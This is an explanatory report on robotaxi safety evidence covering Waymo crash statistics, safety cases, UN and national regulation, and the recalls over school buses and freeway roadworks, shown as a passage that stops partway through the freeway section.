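Two differences between driverless cars and human drivers held under every definition of a reportable crash. First, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and the same was true, or nearly true, of single-vehicle crashes. Second, in rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind, while the driverless cars hit the car in front about once for every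 eight times they were hit.

The shares of each crash type don't measure how often crashes happen, since a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares. The model also agreed with the coded crash type only 74% of the time, and the companies write the descriptions themselves. The model correctly classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that it was, so Jang used the coded damage for the rear-end result.

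| Analysis | Who is behind it | Miles | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's data hub | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS, which insurers fund | 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Claims study | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Jang's comparison of crash types | One author, no institution named | Not needed | Fewer turning and single-vehicle crashes |

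The agreement is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses, but the studies are less independent than they look. The first two analyses both depend on crash reports Waymo filed and mileage it published, and Waymo was a partner in the claims study.

### The deaths so far

At least three people have died in crashes involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. All three crashes involved an empty Waymo, and nobody has blamed the robotaxi for any of them.

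The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Shaban of NBC Bay Area, a speeding vehicle ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, killing a person in one of the other cars, and a dog. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. According to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off.

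The third was in Dallas in August 2026, and it began like the Cruise crash of 2023. An SUV hit a man crossing the road and threw him about 30 feet into a Waymo's lane. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had already detected him from 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5. He struck its left rear side, and the car stopped and stayed put.

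Two of these crashes fall within the hub's areas and dates. RAND's figure of 1.09 is a poor comparison because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved and includes freeways. The IIHS data provide a better one. Human drivers in its four areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

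The fleet had two fatal crashes, where human drivers would be expected to have six. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Any fatal crash missing from the count would weaken the result further. Leaving out the crashes that other people caused doesn't help much, because such crashes must be left out of the human benchmark too. If human drivers were responsible for half of their fatal crashes, the fleet would have none against an expected three, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have none 5% of the time.

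Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles. It points to serious injuries, where the evidence is much stronger, and notes that its software doesn't drink or speed. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that whatever prevents serious injuries prevents deaths about as well. The hub's figures for each city imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one around Phoenix. The two deaths and the 2023 police chase would match those counts exactly, so most of these few serious crashes may have been fatal.

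Engineers also have evidence besides road miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that RAND's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It suggests asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had from design and testing. This can reduce the miles needed, provided the earlier confidence was justified.

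### Objections to the record

#### The software keeps changing

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. As Jang's insurance paper notes, each release changes the risk being insured, and a good record for last year's version does not automatically carry over to the new one. Waymo replies that researchers have always pooled versions when studying features such as automatic braking, and that most of its miles are recent because its fleet has grown so fast.

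As a rough check, subtracting the March update's figures from the June update's leaves about 30 injury crashes in the latest quarter, around 80% fewer than the roughly 160 the benchmark predicts. That reduction is much the same as before.

Injury crashes can reveal a problem with a single software release fairly quickly. Four weeks of driving at four million miles a week normally produces about 11 injury crashes, and a release that doubled the rate would produce about 22. Serious crashes are far too rare to reveal a problem this quickly. Waymo has had one per 90 million miles, so a release that doubled that rate would have about an even chance of running for two months without one.

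#### The average driver is a low bar

Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below the human average does not make a service "safe", because that average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

In RAND's report, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. These shares still allow a rough limit on how much such crashes affect the comparison. If the shares applied to serious injuries and never overlapped, removing all such crashes would cut the expected number from 58 to 27. Three crashes would still be 89% fewer than 27. Alcohol may play a smaller part in moderate injuries, but the gap there is also wide. The benchmark will also change as ordinary cars improve. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles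 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

#### Empty cars can't hurt their passengers

Jang found that 52% of driverless-car crashes involved an empty car. In a set of more severe driverless-car crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. The injury rate was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap.

This affects Waymo's injury figures, but it can't explain the 82% reduction in airbag-deployment crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. It also can't explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

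Driving without passengers also adds miles, and therefore crashes. If each of Waymo's California rides replaced a private-car trip of the same length, the 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would become a reduction of about 65% per trip once the empty miles were counted.

#### Freeways

The hub compares Waymo with human drivers on surface streets. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still limited, but it doesn't separate freeway miles from the total it publishes for each area. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so any freeway miles in that total would overstate Waymo's reduction in crashes. The effect can't be large. Even if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and human drivers never crashed there, the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers would fall from 58 to 52, and Waymo's reduction would be 94%.

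The hub therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Waymo is safe on freeways. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Showing that they are safe in a new city with snow or unfamiliar junctions requires evidence from that city.

#### Harms that are not crashes

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without touching anyone, and crash rates won't include it. Hawkins, writing about an earlier version of the hub, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo's answer addresses only part of this problem. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it counts a car hitting a robotaxi stopped in the road but not two other cars colliding as they swerve around it. Police records treat human drivers the same way, but people don't often leave a row of cars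 stopped at dark junctions.

A fair account would list blocked emergency crews and long stops alongside crash rates. Neither has a human benchmark, and converting minutes of delay into injuries would involve a lot of guesswork.

#### Help from remote staff

Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars request remote help, so outsiders can't tell how much of its safety record is due to the software and how much to the remote staff. This hardly matters for judging the present service, because passengers and pedestrians are exposed to both together, but it matters a great deal for forecasts. If Waymo's fleet grows fivefold and its remote staff only doubles, the past record will come from a system that had 2.5 times as many remote staff per car.

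### What other companies' records show

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, and Waymo had 64. Without Cruise's mileage for the same roads and dates, these counts don't show which fleet was safer. The researchers want regulators to require monthly mileage for each area, separately for cars with and without a driver.

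Zoox had 10 such crashes through 2024, but nearly all of its reported incidents happened with a test driver aboard, so they provide little evidence about its driverless service. With Waymo excluded, the other companies' automated cars, taken together, still hit the vehicle in front far less often than they were hit from behind, although the number of crashes is small.

Tesla claims no "notable" incidents in 380,000 unsupervised miles, but that is too few miles to test much. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and they would have none 29% of the time. They would have no serious-injury crashes 94% of the time. A million miles without any injury crash would be real evidence, but Tesla would have to publish what it counts as notable and where it drove.

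NHTSA's reports do not cover Apollo Go's services in China. To compare Apollo Go's record with Waymo's, researchers would need its driverless kilometres by city, a full list of its crashes, and local police data on human drivers that uses the same definition of an injury.

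## Writing the safety case and obtaining approval

Before launch, a company has few or no driverless miles from which to compile crash records. It therefore has to combine hazard analysis, fault tests, simulation and safety-driver miles into a safety case, a single argument that the service will be safe enough. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and the UN rules of June 2026 extend the idea to driverless cars.

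### From evidence to one claim

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, an analysis or an audit to support it. It must also explain why the sub-claims together establish the top claim.

Suppose a company wants to run 200 driverless cars on city streets with limits of up to 35 mph. Its top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk to anyone within its operational design domain (ODD). A very short version of the case might look like this:

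| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS drives at least as safely as a competent and careful driver | Scenario tests, track runs, 3 million safety-driver miles | Simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones |
| After any foreseeable fault, the car reaches a minimal risk condition | Faults introduced on a closed track, failure-rate calculations | One software bug disables both computers |
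| Wrong answers from remote staff rarely cause harm | Scored answers to recorded scenes, tests with a full queue | The recorded scenes include no school buses |
| The company finds and corrects its own mistakes | Audits, records of past problems and how long each took to fix | Managers have overruled safety staff to meet a launch date |
| These four claims cover the important hazards | Hazard analysis, and how rarely testing turns up a new hazard | Testing took place in one season |

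The first three rows roughly match the groups Waymo uses. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into those that come from the car's behaviour, its architecture and running the service.

Engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage them. A defeater can contradict the claim itself, cast doubt on the evidence, or break the step from the evidence to the claim, as when a well-run test took place on the wrong kind of road. In 2013 John Goodenough and colleagues proposed building confidence by elimination, in which engineers list every reason they can find why a claim might be false, then rule out the reasons one at a time. This method makes an honest case look worse at first because reviewers can see the doubts that remain.

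Evidence for one sub-claim often depends on another. Suppose the cars send one safety-relevant question every 2,000 miles, agents wrongly answer "go" once in 100 times, the ADS catches 95% of those mistakes, and one in 50 of the rest injures someone. That gives

(1 ÷ 2,000) × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.005 injury crashes per million miles.

This rate is far below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, about 3.8, but it assumes that the ADS catches 95% of the mistakes. That figure probably comes from questions where the sensors can catch a mistake, unlike the school-bus question in Austin. If the ADS catches none of the mistakes, the rate is 0.1, twenty times higher. That is still small beside 3.8, but nearly all of the harm could fall on children getting on and off buses.

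### UL 4600 and Waymo's criteria

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies safety cases to autonomous vehicles. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists topics, from sensor faults to maintenance, that the company must cover or justify leaving out, but it sets no maximum crash rate and no test course. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in service. For example, if the case assumes that agents answer 95% of requests within 20 seconds, the company has to measure response times, and a month that falls short is a fault in the case even if nobody was hurt.

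This leaves the company to choose its own pass marks, or acceptance criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a car is ready, and offers twelve criteria. Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, present these criteria as guidelines for approving a deployment. Some cover whether the ADS meets its stated requirements, and others cover how well it performs.

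For hazards in the car's behaviour, Favarò and colleagues sort the criteria along several dimensions, including how badly someone could be hurt and whether the car started the conflict or responded to one. A reviewer can use these dimensions to look for combinations that the safety case has no evidence for. For instance, a case that relied only on Waymo's collision-avoidance scenarios would have no evidence about conflicts the car starts, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist.

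Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) adds a second layer, in which the company must justify that its criteria are sufficient and that its ways of measuring them are credible. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), the journal version of the criteria, warns anyone copying them that they depend on sound safety management and on a company's culture and procedures. The publications describe methods, so outsiders can judge the design of Waymo's argument but not whether a particular software release should have passed.

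### How a reviewer finds the weak points

Circular arguments are easy to write by accident because different teams produce the parts of a safety case. Suppose safety drivers in the imaginary company took over 200 times in 3 million miles, and nobody was injured. The simulation team reruns each takeover and finds that two would have ended in an injury crash, so the company reports a rate of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. In another chapter, the company defends the simulator on the grounds that road testing confirmed its forecast of 0.7. But the road result came from the simulator too. If the simulator is wrong about how pedestrians move, both figures are wrong and still agree.

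A reviewer can find this circular reasoning by noting what each piece of evidence depends on, then following the chain. If the chain leads back to the claim, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the claim. Here the company could restage some of the 200 takeovers on a track with dummies.

Evidence can also be perfectly good and support a different claim. Suppose another company has driven 10 million driverless miles with 12 injury crashes, or 1.2 per million, and cites this to add rainy nights to its service. Only 300,000 of those miles were on rainy nights. There were no crashes in them, but the most that shows, with 95% confidence, is a rate below

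3.0 ÷ 0.3 = 10 per million miles,

which is more than twice the human benchmark for all conditions. The reviewer should ask the same question about the software version, the car model, the city and the measure. A low rate of insurance claims doesn't show that the cars stay out of the way of ambulances.

Unwritten assumptions are harder to find. In 2006 a fire brought down a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. Robotaxi companies with good safety records over tens of millions of miles could make the same mistake.

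### Unreasonable risk and a better average

"Absence of unreasonable risk" comes from ISO 26262. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) collects the definitions in use, including one under which a risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". "Positive risk balance", which is easier to calculate, means that automated vehicles reduce the overall risk in traffic, including by having fewer crashes than an average human driver.

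An overall balance can be positive while some people are worse off. In this invented example, the human total of 21 is close to Waymo's benchmark for serious-injury crashes:

| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | ADS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 16 | 4 | 75% fewer |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 5 | 8 | 60% more |
| Everyone | 21 | 12 | 43% fewer |

Waymo's actual record shows large reductions for pedestrians too. But a company could launch the service in the table, report only the bottom row, and truthfully call it much safer than human driving, even though it puts extra risk on people who never chose to ride in it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore advises against using a national death rate alone, and considers whether a car puts vulnerable road users at greater risk. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for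 Automated Vehicle Safety* also covers legal and ethical questions. In the law reform report behind Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart also discuss how fairly risk is distributed.

The obvious remedy is to require that no group be worse off, but miles driven can prove this only for large groups. If pedestrians and cyclists suffer five serious injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 60 million miles without one to show that they are no worse off. If wheelchair users suffer one in 100 of those injuries, showing the same for them takes 6 billion miles. For small groups, the evidence has to come from the design, including how many wheelchair users are in the training data and whether the car stops for one on a test track.

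Regulators have adopted the broader idea of safety but have not fully worked it out. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157 treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. It remains unclear how a manufacturer should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. The European Commission's 2022 text gives an example rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which at 25 mph is one per 250 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate on the road, so before approval a manufacturer can only argue that its vehicles will meet it.

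### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) have much the same technical content. The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers development, production and service, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company. It must submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and real-world tests. After launch, it must monitor the cars and report safety problems to the authorities. Each car must record safety-related data. According to Sidley, investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface in a standard format.

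The performance requirements are qualitative; for example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Neither text sets a numerical pass mark for driving. The Japanese co-chair of the working group presented the drafts in March 2026 and explained that they rely more on management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

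The authorities can still run tests of their own. Under draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an assessor may choose scenarios based on the safety case's claims, and may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. If a car collides during approval testing, the manufacturer must find the cause and, if the ADS contributed, show what it has changed. The guidance adds no duties, and the UN forum is due to adopt the final version in March 2027.

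#### When and where they bind

The forum voted on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), two committees acted under two treaties that have different effects.

| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals | 1998 Agreement, open to countries with or without type approval |
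| Status in early December 2026 | Waiting for objections | Established |
| When it binds | About 30 January 2027 at the earliest | When a country puts it into national law |
| Where it binds | Member countries that have not objected or opted out | Only countries that have done so |

Regulation 185 is not yet binding. UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month, but members have six months to object under the treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. The United States, China and Canada are outside the 1958 Agreement, so the regulation will not bind them in any case. Australia is a member but doesn't issue type approvals. The EU completes the process by publishing the text in its Official Journal, and can use a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to its own rules (European Commission,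 2025).

GTR 26 obliges members of the 1998 Agreement to consider adopting it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that after a vote, each member is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text, and to give written reasons if it finds that it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy it into law. American safety standards have to be specific and objective, and a duty to be free of unreasonable risk doesn't meet either requirement.

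#### Remote assistance

A robotaxi service can't run without remote staff, but the UN rules barely cover them. Regulation 185 uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In May 2026 the working group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version had not addressed.

Britain submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), for the October meeting. In it, Britain distinguishes remote termination, which disables the ADS until someone lifts the order, from remote fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. It proposes agreeing on definitions first, without adding new duties. Later rules might cover how a car must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

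The group taking this up will first meet on 7–11 December 2026 in The Hague, and its drafts are due by January 2029. If it takes until then, binding rules could take effect in late 2029 at the earliest, because they would still need a vote and another six-month wait.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

| Place | Who decides before launch | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national type-approval authority for the vehicle, then national or local authorities for the service | Safety documents, audits and tests |
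| Great Britain | Government, in separate decisions on the vehicle, its self-driving status and the operator | Type approval, then a test of safe and lawful driving |
| United States | The manufacturer, plus state agencies where a state requires a permit | Self-certification, then whatever the state asks for |
| China | Ministries for vehicle models, cities for services | Staged road tests, and from July 2027 a mandatory national standard |

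In the EU, one country's approval of a vehicle is valid in the others, so a manufacturer has to persuade only one authority. This saves work but makes the other countries depend on that authority's competence. In January, Switzerland asked whether Regulation 185's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept approvals granted elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. The UN group has listed mutual recognition for review.

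Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds three layers to type approval: authorisation of the vehicle as self-driving, a licence for the operator, and regulation in use (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Authorisation also makes a named company answerable for how the car drives. Because the layers are separate, the government could suspend a badly run operator without reopening the approval of a car that works well elsewhere. Much of the secondary legislation still has to be written, so nobody has tested how the layers work together.

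The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection but not how an ADS drives. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards. States regulate automated driving to different degrees. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and its utilities commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the state rules with a federal framework.

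In China, a company usually has to get approval for each stage city by city, from tests with staff aboard to a paid driverless service. National ministries can stop the whole process, as they did after the Wuhan outage. China's representative told the UN group in January that China's national rule builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions. The rule may therefore give Chinese authorities firmer grounds for refusing a car than the UN text gives European authorities.

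Waymo's safety record, the largest published, and the Cruise crash both come from the United States, the country with the least federal checking before launch. Two companies are too few to show which regime works better, but they show that permission to drive on American roads is weak evidence of the quality of a company's safety case.

#### Cars without steering wheels

American law regulates a car's controls more closely than its driving software. A Waymo Jaguar meets the federal standards without an exemption because it has a steering wheel, although nobody uses it. A car without manual controls can fail requirements for a brake pedal, mirrors or windscreen wipers, even if it drives well.

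Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox originally certified that the vehicle met every federal safety standard, which NHTSA began to question in 2023. In August 2025 the agency exempted the cars for demonstrations on public roads, and Zoox had to withdraw its certification. Exemptions for commercial use have come under a separate federal law, which limits each manufacturer to 2,500 vehicles a year. At that rate, a manufacturer would need eight years to build a fleet of 20,000, the size Waymo plans for the end of 2027.

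Changing the standards would remove the need for exemptions. NHTSA has finished a research project on how 81 of them could apply to such vehicles, and its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) asked for comments on the results. The agency planned to propose rule changes in 2026 on gear displays, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights. The UN forum addressed the same problem in one package, adopting 92 amendments to existing regulations alongside Regulation 185.

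NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. It began accepting comments on 31 July 2026 and will do so for a year. The guidance will be voluntary, so a company could ignore any chapter on safety cases and still sell its cars.

### Should regulators rely on safety cases?

The main argument for safety cases is that fixed rules go out of date. A rule that set a minimum score for the prediction stage could not be applied to a car whose single neural network turns camera images directly into steering. With a published set of 100 test scenarios, developers would also know which situations to prepare for. A safety case requires the company to show that its particular design is safe. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft GTR's preference for performance-based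 requirements over prescriptive ones.

Critics object that the company writes its own safety case, knows more than the regulator, and has more to gain from a launch. In 2018, Uber could have claimed that an attentive safety driver backed up its software, and cited the camera in every car as evidence. Its own records of drivers caught using phones would have defeated the claim, but only if someone had included them in the case. An independent assessor helps, though the company often chooses and pays the assessor. Letting the authority add its own defeaters and demand the records needed to answer them would help more.

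Auditing a safety case is also slow and uncertain. If 20 of its 2,000 pieces of evidence are badly wrong and a reviewer checks 100 at random, the chance of missing all 20 is about 36%. If only one piece is wrong, the chance of missing it is 95%. A reviewer does better by starting with the claims that would lead to a death if they were false, and tracing each one to the raw data.

The UN texts don't make this easy. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. A July proposal for the guidance changed a sentence about "effective communication channels" in a company to one about the existence of such channels, which an auditor can confirm without learning whether anyone uses them. End-to-end neural networks also make a convincing safety case much harder to write, even though safety cases are supposed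 to suit new technology. Japan warns in its paper on these networks that it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce what they did or to find the cause of an accident.

The lack of clear numerical thresholds worries both sides. Two competent authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and a manufacturer that can choose between them has a reason to pick the more lenient one. Defenders of the approach reply that nobody knows the right threshold yet, and that a bad one would be hard to remove. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA takes a middle position, welcoming the rules as a beginning that will need refinement.

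Regulators can combine fixed rules with safety cases. Where people already agree on what a car must do, a fixed rule is easier to check and harder to dispute, such as California's 30-second limit for answering emergency calls. An authority could also require that a car never pass a school bus with its stop arms out, and test this on a track with its own bus. The company would then explain in its safety case how the car will recognise the arms in fog.

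## Monitoring the fleet and deciding when to restrict it

A safety case predicts how the cars will behave, and the company can fully check those predictions only once the cars are in service. Its staff then record events, look for patterns, correct the cause and test whether the correction worked. They also decide which driving must stop in the meantime. Waymo went through this process twice between September 2025 and November 2026, first because its cars passed stopped school buses and then because they entered closed freeway lanes. Both times, the violations continued after Waymo installed a fix.

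### What to count

Crash and injury counts are lagging measures because they record harm that has already happened. Leading measures count more frequent events that may precede harm, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

| Measure | Type | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Leading | Late detection of other road users | Hazards the ADS never detects |
| Near misses | Leading | Gaps that were too small | People outside the sensors' view |
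| Rule violations | Leading | Wrong behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet | Signs and signals the software misreads |
| Time blocking traffic | Leading | Cars that cannot continue | Whether an ambulance was waiting |
| Assistance requests | Leading | Scenes the ADS cannot interpret | Scenes it misinterprets with high confidence |
| Crashes | Lagging | Collisions, whoever caused them | Harm without contact |
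| Injuries | Lagging | The harm people most want to prevent | Faults too recent or too rare to have hurt anyone |

A car can drive past a school bus's extended stop arm without braking hard, hitting anything or requesting assistance, so the company also needs reports from outside the car. In Austin, many school buses carry cameras that film vehicles doing this.

Staff also need to tell a pattern from a coincidence. If a fleet averages one event of a particular kind every four weeks, three in one week would happen by chance about once in 460 weeks. But a company that tracks 500 such measures would get roughly one false alarm a week. Engineers can tell whether a cluster is a real pattern by checking whether the events share a software version, a place or a cause.

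Failure counts also need to be compared with how often the cars faced the same situation. In May 2026 Waymo said its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo's filings list 13 wrongful entries into freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May, or about one per 29,000 passages. But most of those passages were probably on city streets, so the failure rate on freeways must have been higher. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate it.

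### What regulators learn, and what they can do

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads if an ADS or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, as PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) explains. NHTSA issued the current version in April 2025, and it took effect that June. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They must also report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

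The 2025 version stopped requiring reports of Level 2 car crashes in which the car needed towing but none of those more serious outcomes occurred. Consumer Reports argues in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the government should have strengthened the programme. In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending it.

The order would have missed nearly all the incidents in this section because they involved no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report prompted the federal school-bus investigation. The agency had one incident on file, but reasoned that there had probably been others because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

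A recall is the main legal response. For a robotaxi, this usually means updating the software, so no car goes back to a dealer. Waymo also has no outside owners to notify. The company must publicly describe the defect, the sequence of events and the remedy, and then file eight quarterly and three annual reports, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

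The date of a recall doesn't reliably show when the danger ended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May, covers software that predates a November 2024 release. In the 2026 flood recall, by contrast, Waymo filed before it had a permanent fix. The school-bus and freeway filings don't include test results, so outsiders can read what Waymo changed but can't judge how well it checked the change.

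If a remedy seems to have failed, NHTSA can open a recall query. The NTSB reconstructs single events, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, often after a year or more, but it can't order a recall or fine anyone. Its work can find causes that the manufacturer's filing doesn't cover, as it did in Austin.

### School buses in Austin

The fault came from an interaction between two functions that each made sense separately. Waymo's ADS already had features to keep a car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

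Most cars got the release in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. This was the first event that Waymo later traced to the fault. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October.

Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

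Meanwhile, Austin's school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The district said five of them happened in November after an update, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Some of the cars involved may not have had the correction yet, because the rollout took 12 days. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law.

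On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop. On 5 December it announced a recall and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios (2025), *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The filing five days later covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 police citations and no collisions.

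The violations continued through December and January, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo passed a bus because a remote agent had given it a wrong answer. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. Another violation occurred on 25 March.

The correction may have fixed the original fault, but it could not have prevented the remote agent's mistake that the NTSB reported. Engineers who counted only events with the original cause would have judged the correction a success, even though illegal passes continued. They should count every illegal pass when deciding whether the problem is over, because a child crossing the road faces the same danger whatever the cause.

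In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the software fix. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

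### How long a clean spell must last

Nineteen violations between mid-August and late November is about 1.3 a week. By the same calculation used for deaths, if the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing no violations falls to 5% over a period in which 3.0 would be expected, which is 3.0 ÷ 1.3 = 2.3 weeks. A shorter period without violations is weak evidence that anything has changed.

This assumes that the cars meet as many stopped school buses as before. The Thanksgiving and Christmas breaks don't count, because the buses aren't running. If Waymo pulled half its cars out of Austin, the spell would have to last 4.6 school weeks.

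Even a valid 2.3-week spell without violations shows only that the rate has probably fallen. A fix that halved the violations would produce such a spell 22% of the time. Showing that the rate has fallen by at least 90% takes 3.0 ÷ 0.13 = 23 school weeks without violations, well over half a school year.

The company also has to fix the starting date in advance. If the rate stayed at 1.3 incidents a week, a 36-week school year would contain about two incident-free periods of that length by chance, and someone choosing the date afterwards could pick one of them.

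Waymo's reply to the recall query is much stronger evidence than two weeks without a violation. There were about 20 school weeks from late March to early November, and the old rate would have produced 26 violations in that time. If there were really none, the rate has fallen by nearly 90%. But police don't cite every violation, so the district's camera footage would be a better check. The result also isn't evidence that the 2025 fix worked, because violations continued for months after it.

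### Freeways, from May to November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. According to the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo's committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the company tracked closures.

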